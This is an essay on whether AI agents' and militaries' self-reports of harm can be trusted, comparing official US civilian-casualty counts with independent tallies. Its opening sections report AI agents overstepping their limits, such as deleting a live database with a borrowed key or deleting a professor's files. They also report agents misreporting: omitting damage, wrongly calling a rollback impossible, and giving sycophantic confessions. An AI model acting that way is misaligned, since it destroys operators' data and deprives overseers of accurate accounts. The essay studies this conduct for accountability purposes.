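# Can AI self-reports of harm be trusted for accountability?

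## What a self-report of harm can and cannot show

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to take actions such as running code, editing files, sending messages and using other companies' services. Agents now do long tasks with little supervision, and when something goes wrong, the first account often comes from the agent itself. A self-report is an account of harm from whoever caused it, whether an agent, a company or an army. An admission is a self-report that says harm occurred or that the reporter broke its instructions. Silence is a report that mentions no harm, or no report at all. To find out what happened and who should be held accountable, investigators need to know how much weight to give admissions and silence.

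PocketOS is a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database that those businesses relied on. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, traced the loss to a routine job in staging, the test copy of the company's system. The agent hit a mismatch in login credentials, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Within nine seconds, the command had deleted a storage volume and the backups on it.

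Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The agent replied, "I violated every principle I was given." It said it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, had not read Railway's documentation, and had run a destructive command that nobody asked for.

The admission was true on the central fact. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the command arrived with a valid key and that Railway's system carried it out. But the reply that Crane quoted does not mention the borrowed key, the lost backups, or the separate offsite copies that Railway kept. Crane did not know about the offsite copies either. He wrote that the newest recoverable backup was three months old, and he did not confirm that the data was back until the following Monday, as Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a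 company's entire database in 9 seconds*. The admission also came only after Crane had learned of the deletion and asked about it.

### Who answers

Holding someone accountable for a harm means establishing what happened, settling who answers for it, and deciding what follows. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor, either a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is only supplying information. Publishing records is not enough either, because it does not oblige anyone in particular to examine them.

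An AI agent can explain what it did and answer questions for as long as anyone asks, but it cannot pay compensation, lose a licence or stand trial. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (November 2026) describes how Claude deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago. Claude told him, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness," but the apology had no consequences for the agent. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox.

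An agent's account is evidence about conduct for which people or organisations are responsible. In the PocketOS case, several companies could be responsible. Anthropic, the developer, trained the model. Cursor built the product around it. PocketOS, the operator, put the agent to work and had left a powerful key in a file. Railway ran an irreversible deletion without asking for confirmation. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off the question of the model's share of the blame. PocketOS and Railway also disagreed about the key, and the agent's apology does not help settle who was right. Crane wrote that every Railway key carried full powers, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower keys existed but that Railway had not made the choice obvious.

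An agent's account of harm differs from an institution's, though the two are easily confused. An agent reports on its own actions, usually within a single task. An operator or developer reports on its systems: how many incidents there were, how serious they were, and what it has changed since. It also has customers and lawyers to consider. Its count may draw on its agents' reports, in which case any harm an agent left out will be missing even if nobody at the company hid anything. A government reporting on its military operations relies on civilian harm assessments, the military's internal reviews of whether an operation killed or injured civilians. These reviews pass through a chain of command, and their findings can have legal and reputational consequences.

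One party's account can also rely on another's. Crane presented the agent's reply as proof against two vendors, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing". The operator's claim about its suppliers therefore rested partly on the agent's claim about itself.

### Four places to lose a case

A harm is reported only if the reporter notices it, records it, judges that it counts, and discloses it. If any of these steps fails, there is no report, and outsiders cannot tell from its absence which step failed.

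An agent can miss a harm because it doesn't look for the evidence. The PocketOS agent did not check whether the volume it was about to delete also served the live system. *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that work through a computer's screen, includes a test in which the decisive fact was in an email outside the agent's path through the task. In two sets of runs, agents opened the email 0% and 6% of the time and took the harmful action 98.7% and 92.7% of the time. In eight of the nine runs where an agent opened the email, it stopped. When the evidence was on their path, agents generally saw it and recognised the harm, but often acted anyway. The experiment tested action, not reporting, but it is a reason to distinguish whether an agent notices a harm from what it does with that knowledge.

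Once someone notices a harm, they also need a usable record of it. Railway's deletion cascaded through its records, so the customer's screen showed the backups as unavailable even though the offsite copies still existed. A customer who relied on that screen would misreport the damage without meaning to.

Deciding what counts as harm is easy to miss because it can look like bookkeeping. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small open-weight models ordinary jobs on test databases. They measured damage by comparing each database before and after the run, and never treated the agent's account as evidence. One job named five tables that the business used and told the agent to remove everything else. The list omitted a backup copy of the orders table, and agents often deleted it. Those deletions could be judged as harm or as obedience to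 the instruction. With the databases' default permissions, 392 runs ended in permanent loss. In 215 of them, from this job and one about freeing disk space, only the backup copy was lost and the original orders survived. Deciding that a lost backup is not harm would therefore cut the total by more than half, even if no deletion were concealed.

People who worry about dishonest AI are usually worried about disclosure. In the same experiments, 739 runs by the main set of models caused damage, and 123 of those ended with no report, in all but one case because the agent had used up its allotted turns. Of the 616 reports that were written, at least 26 missed or denied the damage. An automatic check had flagged 49, but the researchers read them all and cleared 23. About a fifth of the damaging runs therefore left no usable account, mostly because the agent wrote no report. The true share may be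 higher, because a report passed the check if it merely named the object that had changed, and nobody reread the ones that passed. Stronger models may do better or worse than these.

The reporting rate is the share of actual harmful events that appear in the self-report. An event must pass all four steps to be reported, so moderate losses at each step compound. If every step lets through 62% of the cases that reach it, the reporting rate is 0.62⁴, or about 15%, even if nobody lied.

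### Honest and wrong

Honesty is saying what one believes. Accuracy is being right. Crane was honest about his three-month-old backup, and mistaken.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built *The MASK Benchmark* to test language models for this difference. They first gave a model a reason to say something false about a fact, then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treated consistent answers as the model's belief. They scored the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief, and the belief as inaccurate if it contradicted the facts. Across 27 models, now long out of date, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

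The test has an important limit here because it counts false statements but not the withholding of true ones. An agent that says nothing about a deleted table would not count as lying. Applying the definition also requires some way to tell what a model believes. Where researchers cannot do this, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined".

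Even if we knew an AI was honest, its reports of harm could still be wrong. *Truthful AI* (2021) argued that requiring only honesty would probably be insufficient, since an honest system can still systematically state falsehoods. A perfectly honest agent that seldom checks the results of its work will report very few harms, because it will believe it has caused very few. An agent can also mistakenly overstate harm. In 2025, a Replit coding agent told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback then restored the data.

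### What an admission is worth, and what silence is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. One starts with the chance of harm before hearing any report. Then one asks how often this particular report would appear if harm had occurred, and how often it would appear if nothing had gone wrong. Evidence is strong when those two frequencies are far apart. In symbols, for an admission:

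P(harm | admission) = P(admission | harm) × P(harm) ÷ P(admission)

The left side is the chance of harm given an admission. The denominator is the share of all tasks that lead to an admission, true or false.

Suppose an operator's agents complete 100,000 tasks and cause harm in 2,000 (2%) of them. Suppose also that the agents admit 15% of those harms and falsely admit harm in 0.1% of the 98,000 harmless tasks. These figures are invented for the example. The operator then receives 300 true admissions and 98 false ones, so about 75% of admissions are true. Of the 99,602 tasks without an admission, 1,700 (1.7%) caused harm. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with agents admitting 90% of harms.

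| Per 100,000 tasks | Reporting rate 15% | Reporting rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with an admission | 300 | 1,800 |
| Harmful, with silence | 1,700 | 200 |
| Harmless, with a false admission | 98 | 98 |
| Harmless, with silence | 97,902 | 97,902 |
| Chance of harm after an admission | 75% | 95% |
| Chance of harm after silence | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The poor reporter's admissions are useful evidence, but its silence is close to useless for most purposes. An admission raises the probability that harm occurred from 2% to 75%, while silence lowers it only to 1.7%.

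This asymmetry arises because, under the first set of assumptions, an admission is 150 times as likely after harm as after a harmless task (15% against 0.1%). Silence is common after both (85% and 99.9%), so it is weak evidence that a task was harmless. When harm is rare, silence leaves a fraction of the original risk roughly equal to one minus the reporting rate. The reporting rate would have to rise a long way to make silence reassuring, since a rate of 15% leaves about 85% of the original risk, 50% leaves about half, and 90% leaves about a tenth.

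Admissions are less reliable when false ones are more common. If 1% of harmless tasks drew a false admission instead of 0.1%, the operator in the first example would receive 980 of them alongside the 300 true ones, and the chance of harm after an admission would drop from 75% to 23%. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, reporting on PocketOS, cautioned that agents can be sycophantic, writing what they expect the user wants to read. An angry question that presumes guilt could therefore draw an apology from an agent that did nothing wrong. In Crane's case, the deletion was beyond doubt before the agent replied, so its reply added little evidence that harm had occurred. The reply could add detail about how it happened, and Railway was able to check some of that. The agent's stated reasons, such as having guessed, are harder for any outsider to confirm.

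When an AI agent reports no harm, asking it again adds little evidence that no harm occurred. Under Bayes' rule, several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only to the extent that they are independent. An agent that never noticed the damage will report none every time it is asked, so its repeated answers are not independent.

How much the absence of a report tells us depends on the reporting rate, which cannot be worked out from self-reports alone, however many there are. The operator in the example sees 398 tasks with an admission of harm and 99,602 without. An operator with only 300 harmful tasks, all of them admitted, would see nearly the same numbers. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to compare the self-reports with an independent count, made by a body that did not cause the harm and does not answer to those who did. The best-documented comparisons of this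 kind concern armed forces, whose counts of the civilians they have killed are far lower than independent counts.

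## How far military counts fall below independent ones

In August 2014, a coalition led by the United States began bombing the armed group Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria. The coalition reviewed claims that its strikes had killed civilians and published the results. By March 2022 it had acknowledged 1,437 civilian deaths, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US quietly releases new report on civilian casualties*. Airwars, a London nonprofit that monitors civilian harm from military strikes, estimated between 8,192 and 13,243. If the true number lay in that range, the coalition acknowledged between 11% and 18% of the civilian deaths it caused.

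The ratio of the official count to Airwars' barely changed over the years, which suggests that slow reviews could explain only some of the gap. In September 2018 the official figure was 1,114, or 17% of Airwars' 6,575, according to The Soufan Center's *Killing Civilians to Save Civilians in the Fight Against ISIS* (2018). Over the next three and a half years, the coalition added 323 deaths, while the low end of Airwars' estimate grew by about 1,600.

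### How Airwars counts

Airwars works mostly remotely. According to its *Methodology*, researchers search local-language news and social media every day for claims of civilian harm. Their sources include residents' Facebook groups, pages that commemorate the dead, video of the aftermath and other monitoring groups' records. They archive what they find, raise it with the military concerned where they can, and grade each incident. The figures below cover the whole war against ISIS and come from a later snapshot, Airwars' *US-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*. By then Airwars' estimate had risen slightly, while the official count was still 1,437.

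| Grade | What earns it | Incidents | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | A military has accepted responsibility, or two or more credible sources report the harm and a strike nearby was likely or confirmed | 1,538 | 8,220–13,294 |
| Weak | Only one source reports the harm | 434 | 2,391–2,815 |
| Contested | Sources disagree about who caused it | 778 | 7,870–12,564 |
| Discounted | The dead were fighters, or someone else was probably responsible | 233 | 696–1,083 |

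Airwars' headline estimate uses only the first row. Adding all the weak and contested incidents would cut the coalition's reporting rate to between 5% and 8%. That would be unfair to the coalition, because Russian, Syrian or Iraqi forces may have caused many of the contested deaths. Leaving out every contested incident probably overstates the coalition's reporting rate.

Airwars gives ranges because nobody can determine most of these tolls from outside. The Conversation's *Syria and Iraq* attributes the width of the ranges to lack of access to cities such as Aleppo and Raqqa. An Airwars range covers only reported deaths and is not a statistical margin of error. It makes no allowance for unreported deaths or for the chance that a report graded "fair" is entirely false.

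If the coalition had admitted half of the civilian deaths it caused, the true toll would be 2,874, twice the 1,437 it acknowledged. At the low end of its range, Airwars counts about 6,800 deaths that the coalition does not. Nearly four in five of those deaths would have to be made up, be deaths of fighters, or have been caused by someone else.

The coalition accepted a somewhat larger share of incidents than of deaths. It accepted 342 incidents, or 22% of the number in Airwars' first row. The accepted incidents therefore killed fewer people than average, or the coalition counted fewer deaths in them than Airwars did, or both. In the reviews it released in March 2022, the coalition accepted ten of 68 cases and acknowledged 18 deaths in them. Responsible Statecraft reported that Airwars' range for the same incidents was 45 to 166 deaths.

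### Raqqa, with researchers on the ground

Remote counts rely on local reports, which may not be true. Amnesty International and Airwars were able to check many of them in Raqqa, the Syrian city that ISIS used as its capital and that the coalition attacked from June to October 2017. Airwars' *At least 1,600 civilians died in US-led Coalition actions at Raqqa* (2019) describes their joint study, which put the civilian death toll at 1,600 or more. The coalition had admitted 159 deaths by then, about a tenth of that number.

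Amnesty's researchers spent about two months in the city over four visits. They inspected more than 200 strike sites and interviewed more than 400 witnesses and survivors. More than 3,000 volunteers went through satellite images to work out when each of 11,000 destroyed buildings was hit. Airwars contributed its records of 429 incidents that local people had reported. The two organisations gathered over 1,000 names, of which Amnesty confirmed 641 on the ground. For the rest, they relied on several sources that agreed.

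Those 641 names are the strongest evidence in the study. Even if everything else in it is wrong, the coalition's count of 159 deaths is only about a quarter of the number named. A later study by RAND, a research centre working for the Pentagon, put the deaths at 744 to 1,600, according to Al-Monitor (2022). The coalition's count is about a fifth of the lower figure.

The fieldwork also tested Airwars' remote estimate. When the battle ended in 2017, Airwars had estimated that coalition strikes had killed at least 1,300 civilians in Raqqa. Local sources blamed the coalition for more than 3,200 deaths, so Airwars had left more than half of the alleged deaths out of its estimate. The estimate rose once researchers reached the city.

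The coalition did not accept the result. A spokesperson told Airwars that Amnesty had supplied 86 new allegations. The coalition had already ruled on 43, accepting some and rejecting others that did not match its strike records, and had asked Amnesty for more information about the other 43. The following month, the Pentagon's annual report listed 162 deaths in Raqqa (The World, *Pentagon's civilian death count was off by a factor of 10*).

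### Visiting every strike in three places

The Raqqa study and Airwars' wider count both depend heavily on reports of harm, so a remote monitor can miss a family's deaths if nobody posts about them. Two journalists avoided this problem by choosing areas first and then visiting the site of every strike in them, whether or not anyone had complained.

For *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) reported from northern Iraq over 18 months and visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes. Their systematic sample contains all 103 strikes that hit three areas during ISIS rule: the centre of Shura, a small town; the centre of Qaiyara, a larger town; and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of eastern Mosul. They went door to door, compared satellite images from before and after the strikes, and excluded buildings destroyed by ground fighting or demolition. At each site they looked for bomb fragments and signs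 of ISIS, and they checked every reported death with local officials, security forces or health workers.

The coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157. In the sample of strikes investigated on the ground, one in five had killed a civilian, which is 31 times the official rate. In Airwars' interview *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), Khan said that the strikes in the sample had killed 75 civilians and that the coalition had acknowledged none of those deaths.

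Iraq's air force was also bombing these places, so some of the 75 were not the coalition's responsibility. Khan and Gopal gave the coordinates to US Air Force analysts at the base that directed the air war. The analysts found that 30 of the 103 sites lay within 50 metres of a strike in the coalition's log, and called those probable coalition strikes. Six of the 30 had killed at least 21 civilians in all. Widening the limit to 600 metres brought in 65 strikes, of which 15 had killed at least 54 civilians. At both distances, roughly one in five strikes had killed civilians.

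The rate of six in 30 comes from a small sample. If the 30 were chosen at random, a standard 95% interval would run from about 10% to 37%, and even the bottom of that interval is about 15 times the official rate. A more serious problem is that all three places were built-up. The coalition's 14,000 strikes presumably included many on open ground, where fewer civilians were at risk, so the ratio of 31 may be too high for Iraq as a whole. The ratio could also be too low, because the sample left out western Mosul, where the bombing may have killed the most civilians, and all strikes after December 2016, when more commanders gained the power to call them in. Gopal also noted that families of ISIS members had fled or were in camps, so any children they had lost are missing from the count.

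The survey also suggests that Airwars misses many civilian deaths. In downtown Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes had killed 43 civilians. Khan checked Airwars' records against the sample there and was certain of at least two matches. If the real number was not much higher, remote monitoring had missed most of the deadly strikes in a town of about one square mile. One of those strikes brought a staircase down on children sheltering beneath it and killed two of them, aged eight and five. Khan and Gopal found no record of their deaths in any public database. Chris Woods, then Airwars' director, told them Airwars "may be significantly underreporting deaths in Iraq" because local reporting there was weak. If he was right, the coalition's true reporting rate was lower than the estimated 11% to 18%.

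### The US report on 2025

A 2018 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress each year how many civilians its operations have killed. The report for 2025, the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, reached Congress on August 10, 2026, according to Human Rights Watch. In it, the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) accepts that US forces killed 153 civilians and injured 243 that year, the largest such admission in years. All of them were in Yemen, where the United States bombed the Houthis, the armed movement that controls the capital, for seven weeks in spring 2025. The department accepts an incident when the evidence makes it more likely than not that a US operation harmed civilians.

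Three air strikes caused all 153 deaths. The first killed five people in Sanaa, the capital, on April 6. The second killed 80 at the port of Ras Isa on April 17, and the third killed 68 at a migrant detention centre in Saada on April 28. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) gives at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents for the whole campaign.

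The Pentagon has admitted about 68% of the deaths that Airwars counted in Yemen, a far larger share than the coalition ever admitted in Iraq and Syria, but only about 10% of the incidents. The other 70 or so deaths are spread over at least 27 incidents, an average of fewer than three in each. The Pentagon's count is therefore fairly informative about the campaign's overall toll, but it understates how often US strikes killed civilians by a factor of about ten. It also leaves the relatives of people killed in the smaller incidents without any admission.

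The share of incidents that the Pentagon accepts may still rise. It says it is assessing 15 more incidents in Yemen after reports from nongovernmental organisations. If it accepted all of them, and all were on Airwars' list, the share would reach 60%. Past practice gives some reason to doubt that it will accept them all. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025), which covers 2024, acknowledges two deaths, neither of them in Yemen, and lists eight reports of harm in Yemen as still under assessment. The next edition gives no outcome for those eight. The Pentagon does sometimes acknowledge deaths years later, and that edition adds nine from 2018, eight in Iraq and one in Somalia.

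Airwars had referred all three of the accepted incidents to the US military, which is evidence that its remote method finds real cases. The death tolls were also close. For Ras Isa, Airwars counted at least 84 deaths, and the official count was 80. For Sanaa, the Pentagon counted five deaths and Airwars three to four, which suggests that a military that accepts a case can know of deaths that outsiders missed.

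The Pentagon's figures need checking even when it admits harm. For Saada, the table in its report lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but the paragraph beneath lists 47 killed and 68 injured. The total of 153 deaths uses the table's figure. If the paragraph is right, the total is 132, and the Pentagon's share of the deaths Airwars counted drops from 68% to 59%. The cover also has the previous year's reference number and date, April 4, 2025, which is before any of the three strikes.

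The Pentagon's count can also depend heavily on whom it considers a civilian. In 2025 US forces began attacking boats that the government said belonged to "narco-terrorists". The Pentagon's report mentions strikes on such people in the Western Hemisphere and refers readers to the legal definitions of civilians and combatants. The responsible command found no incident there that had probably harmed civilians, so the Pentagon's civilian count for those waters is zero. Human Rights Watch says the strikes had killed at least 221 people by August 2026, and calls the killings extrajudicial executions. That total covers part of 2026, so it cannot simply be added to the 153.

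The count covers only weapons that US forces operated themselves, so it leaves out any civilians whom allies killed with American help. Airwars also objects that the Pentagon acknowledges no harm from its declared strikes in Nigeria and Syria in 2025.

### What the militaries say in reply

In 2017 Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had just finished commanding the coalition, wrote a long rebuttal of Airwars, which Airwars (2017) published in full. He argued that outsiders could not do the detailed assessments that the coalition did, and that they often relied on "scant information phoned-in or posted by questionable sources". Of 270 allegations from Airwars that the coalition had assessed, he wrote, it had found 258 not credible. For 119 of these, the reason was that the coalition had no strike nearby. (His 258 also included some cases that he described as still under assessment.)

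His first point is partly right. A military has the coordinates and times of its strikes, video from the aircraft, and intelligence about the target, and almost none of this is public. An outsider who sees a bombed house in Mosul may be unable to tell whose bomb hit it. The grade "contested" exists for such cases and covers a quarter of the incidents in Airwars' records of the war. The Department of War makes the same argument in its report on 2025, adding that uncorroborated information from media reports or interviews can be incomplete or inaccurate.

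But missing strike data cannot explain the gap that Khan and Gopal found. The Air Force's own analysts matched 30 strikes to the log, which left little doubt about who dropped the bombs. Those strikes killed at least 21 civilians, and the coalition had acknowledged none of them.

The log was also incomplete. The analysts judged it unlikely that the coalition had hit Qaiyara's water plant, because the nearest strike on record was 600 metres away. Khan and Gopal then found that the coalition itself had uploaded a video of a direct hit on the plant. Some of the 119 allegations that Townsend dismissed because no nearby strike was on record may also have involved strikes missing from the log, though nobody has published a case-by-case check.

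Aerial video also has limits. Woods told The World that most civilians in Raqqa died when the buildings they were in collapsed on them, which a camera overhead would often have missed. Coalition investigators did not visit the sites, although Donatella Rovera, who led Amnesty's work there, saw American soldiers driving around the city. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded US air forces in the region, conceded to Khan and Gopal that getting at the truth had "got to be a combination of both" what his side could see from altitude and what the two of them heard from people on the ground.

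Townsend's second objection, that local claims can be false, is harder to dismiss. The Lowy Institute's *War reporting 101* makes the same case: some groups allege civilian deaths without knowing the facts, and others spread claims they know are false. ISIS had strong reasons to lie. Airwars concedes that it often cannot follow up or verify what it collects, and that it sometimes links to militants' propaganda, which it labels. It does filter claims, and it discounted 233 incidents and cut the Raqqa count from more than 3,200 alleged deaths to 1,300. But it could still grade a false story as "fair" if two outlets repeated it, particularly if the second had copied the first.

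The best way to test how often that happens is to investigate on the ground, which researchers have done in only a few places. Checks in Raqqa and Qaiyara both suggested that remote counts were too low, but they covered only one city and one small town, and the same may not hold where armed groups control the news more tightly. The Loop's *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns* adds that monitors differ in what they set out to record. Airwars investigates individual allegations of civilian harm, while ACLED, a large database of political violence, logs violent events of many kinds, and neither gives a complete picture. On this evidence, only an implausibly large error could close the gap for Iraq and Syria, but it is uncertain whether the coalition admitted 5% of the deaths or 25%.

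The official and independent counts also depend on each other. Airwars marks an incident as confirmed when a military accepts it, and militaries accept incidents that Airwars has sent them. How much militaries rely on outside reports seems to vary. Khan and Gopal wrote in 2017 that most of the deaths the coalition acknowledged came from its own internal reports, whereas Rovera said in 2019 that most of the Raqqa cases the Pentagon counted had come first from organisations like hers. In Yemen, all three cases had come first from such organisations. The dependence between the counts makes it harder to estimate how many deaths appear on neither list, because the usual statistical methods work best when the lists are independent.

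### Most countries publish less

The American record has gaps, but it is unusually open. Airwars, which campaigned for the annual report, calls the United States one of the only countries whose military publicly reports the human toll of its actions. Article 36's *Tracking civilian harm from use of EWIPA* (2025) quotes an international declaration on explosive weapons in towns and cities, which commits states to collect and publish data on civilian harm only "where feasible and appropriate".

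The Civilian Protection Monitor, a yearly comparison of the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, is itself an Airwars project. Its latest findings, reported in Airwars' *New analysis reveals extent of US erosion of civilian protection commitments*, are that the United States got worse in 2025 on almost every measure, including public reporting and investigations. The Netherlands improved by setting up public channels for reporting harm, opening investigations into allegations and working with outside groups on policy.

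Britain's Ministry of Defence has acknowledged a single civilian death from its air strikes on ISIS in Iraq and Syria, a claim that The Conversation examined. The ministry said its figures for enemy dead and wounded were only estimates because it could not visit strike sites in Syria. When Amnesty published earlier findings on Raqqa in 2018, the defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, told Parliament they were "disgraceful", according to Amnesty International UK's *Syria*. The Monitor has since concluded that Britain has no system for tracking or investigating civilian casualties, and a tribunal case in 2025 revealed that a minister can reject an allegation before it is published. A count from a military without a tracking system is very weak evidence that its strikes killed only one civilian.

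## Where military self-assessment loses cases

On January 6, 2017, an air strike in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul killed 16 civilians, including three children of a man named Rafi Al Iraqi. The American military opened a review after the deaths appeared in news reports and an ISIS propaganda video. Its staff found that a strike had hit a house in Zerai that day, which planners had believed only ISIS fighters used. The 1 minute and 22 seconds of footage from after the strike showed no dead civilians, and the staff rejected the claim of civilian deaths. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after the New York Times had pursued the case for years.

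Those 16 people dropped out of the official count without anyone having to lie. Azmat Khan, who had surveyed Iraqi strike sites with Anand Gopal, told the story in the Times in December 2021, in articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. The newspaper had used freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 reviews of strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had accepted 216 of the 1,311 reports, about one in six.

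Congress also ordered an outside assessment of the procedure, which the Pentagon assigned to RAND. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with more than 80 people and a random sample from over 3,000 military documents. Larry Lewis, a member of the RAND team, was also a source for the Times, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

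### Receiving a report

A review begins when someone reports possible harm. A pilot or a video analyst may notice a civilian in the rubble, or staff may find signs of harm in the post-strike damage check, which was optional until 2019. Otherwise the report comes from residents, journalists or monitoring groups.

A 2018 study by the US Joint Staff found that military sources had identified 168 of 191 accepted incidents (88%) in the war on ISIS, yet outside reports accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties that the military identified from 2015 to 2017. McNerney and colleagues explain that the military is fairly good at spotting people hit in the open or in vehicles, usually in small numbers, but much worse at spotting people inside buildings, where one bomb can kill dozens. A military that relied only on its own observers could therefore find most of the incidents it eventually accepts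 and still miss most of the casualties.

The military will probably not review a death inside a building unless someone outside the military reports it. The Times files cannot show how often this happens, because they contain only cases that someone reported.

### Matching it to a strike

Staff next compare the reported place and time with the military's strike logs, and most rejected reports get no further. In the Times files, about a quarter of rejected reports failed because they lacked detail, such as a specific location or a 48-hour window. More than half failed because staff found no strike at the reported place, or too many that might fit. So in at least three-quarters of rejections, the military had failed to connect the report to a strike, rather than concluded that civilians were unharmed.

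Many of those rejections were probably right, since other air forces were bombing the same cities. But the lack of a matching strike is good evidence only if the log is complete. According to McNerney and colleagues, staff typed some entries by hand. One American operator told them that data was missing, "but I can't tell you how much". Some reviewers could not open the classified network that held the official strike assessments. After the military replaced the system that stored strike video, an official had to fly to another country to fetch a hard copy of the database. Self-defence strikes, which crews carried out at short notice, often left the thinnest records. After one intense series of strikes in Iraq, ten people had to reconstruct three days of events before anyone could tell whether a coalition bomb had hit a particular building.

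Reviewers can also search a good log for the wrong location. In January 2017, people reported on social media that a strike on a funeral in western Mosul had killed civilians. An officer looked for strikes around the nearest cemetery, found none and closed the case. But Muslim funerals rarely take place at cemeteries, and the mourners had gathered outside the dead man's home. The video that came with the reports opened on the entrance to a house. The Times found that the strike had killed 11 people.

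### Watching the video

If a report matches a strike, reviewers look at whatever the aircraft filmed. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of Afghanistan in 2010 in which, in 19 of 21 cases, ground investigators found civilian casualties that the aerial video review had missed. That rate may be too high for strikes in general, because the sample is small and contains only cases that troops investigated on the ground.

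The clips were often too short to show even what a camera could have recorded. People in Iraq and Syria had learned that a second bomb might follow the first, so rescuers frequently waited before approaching. A minute of footage would miss them and anyone they carried out. Sometimes there was no footage, because equipment had failed, no aircraft had been filming, or the unit had not kept the recording as required. Reviewers then used the lack of footage as a reason to reject the report.

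The military could have asked people who were there, and two studies of military documents measured how often it did. Center for Civilians in Conflict's *In Search of Answers*, a joint project with Columbia Law School, covers 228 investigations. These were fuller inquiries than the quick reviews in the Times files, and most of the period they cover was before the war on ISIS.

| | Times files | *In Search of Answers* |
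|---|---|---|
| Type of document | Quick reviews of reported harm | Fuller investigations |
| Number | 1,311 | 228 |
| Period | September 2014 to January 2018 | 2002 to 2015 |
| Countries | Iraq, Syria | Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria |
| Investigators visited the site | 1 case (0.1%) | 16% |
| Investigators interviewed people from outside the military | 2 cases (0.2%) | 21.5% |

The difference between the columns does not prove that standards collapsed, because a quick review requires less than an investigation and the United States had large ground forces in Afghanistan but few troops in Syria. But the military interviewed no civilian witnesses in more than three-quarters of its fuller investigations. Some investigators who could not reach a site asked witnesses to meet them elsewhere or asked local people for photographs. Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates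 Civilian Harm* reports that those who did neither rarely explained why, and that their superiors accepted the findings anyway.

Visiting the site of a strike can change what an investigation finds. In March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers brought down a building in the al-Jadida district of Mosul. Neither the Americans nor their Iraqi allies knew that civilians were sheltering inside. A team of 12 spent several weeks on the case, inspected the site twice, and found that more than 100 civilians had died, many of them on the lower floors, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020).

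Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the war, told the Times that investigators might be unable to reach sites in hostile territory. That is a fair defence for many of these cases, but the military can also accept a report without a visit. It admitted all three of the deadly strikes in Yemen in 2025 on the basis of intelligence, imagery and public sources, and the Department of War wrote that fighting in the area had ruled out visits and interviews. Reviewers who cannot visit a site know less, so they should be less confident whether they reject a report or accept it.

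### More likely than not

The military's standard for accepting a report is "more likely than not", which officials read as a probability of 51%. McNerney and colleagues found that reviewers often demanded more, particularly for strikes on buildings. When military imagery showed no dead civilians, reviewers tended to conclude that no civilians had died. In practice, a report needed positive proof from the military's own sources.

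Bayes' rule shows why this is a mistake. Suppose that a report has a 60% chance of being true before anyone watches the video. Suppose also that aerial video misses casualties in 19 of 21 cases, as in Afghanistan, and never shows casualties that did not happen. The chance that the report is true after a clean video is then:

0.6 × (19/21) ÷ (0.6 × (19/21) + 0.4) ≈ 0.58

The report still meets the standard, because a camera that misses nearly all harm would usually show none whether or not any occurred. A video showing no harm would bring the probability that this report is true below 50% only if the camera caught more than a third of real cases.

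On March 20, 2017, American forces bombed a school near Raqqa that they believed 30 ISIS fighters were using. Reports of civilian deaths followed, but the military, which had no image confirming them, rejected them. Researchers from Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission then interviewed local people, including relatives of the dead, and learned that civilians had been living in the school and that few had survived. The military reversed its decision. In other cases that McNerney and colleagues read, reviewers rejected a report before finding all of the military's own footage, and the missing footage then proved them wrong.

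Reviewers judged witness accounts more strictly than their own footage. In April 2015, a strike on an electrical substation in eastern Mosul killed people who had come to rescue others. A witness correctly reported that three bombs hit the substation, but said the third came 15 minutes after the second and did not explode. The reviewers rejected the report as inconsistent with their records. They accepted it only after the Times visited the site and told them that at least 18 people had died.

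Reviewers also begin with the file that justified the strike. Inkstick's *The US Undercounts Civilian Deaths Again* describes a loop in which the Pentagon used the same information to choose the target and to judge who had been harmed. In Zerai, the staff's messages after the strike mentioned a wounded man whom others were helping out of the ruins. The planners had classed the house as an ISIS headquarters, so the staff took him for a fighter.

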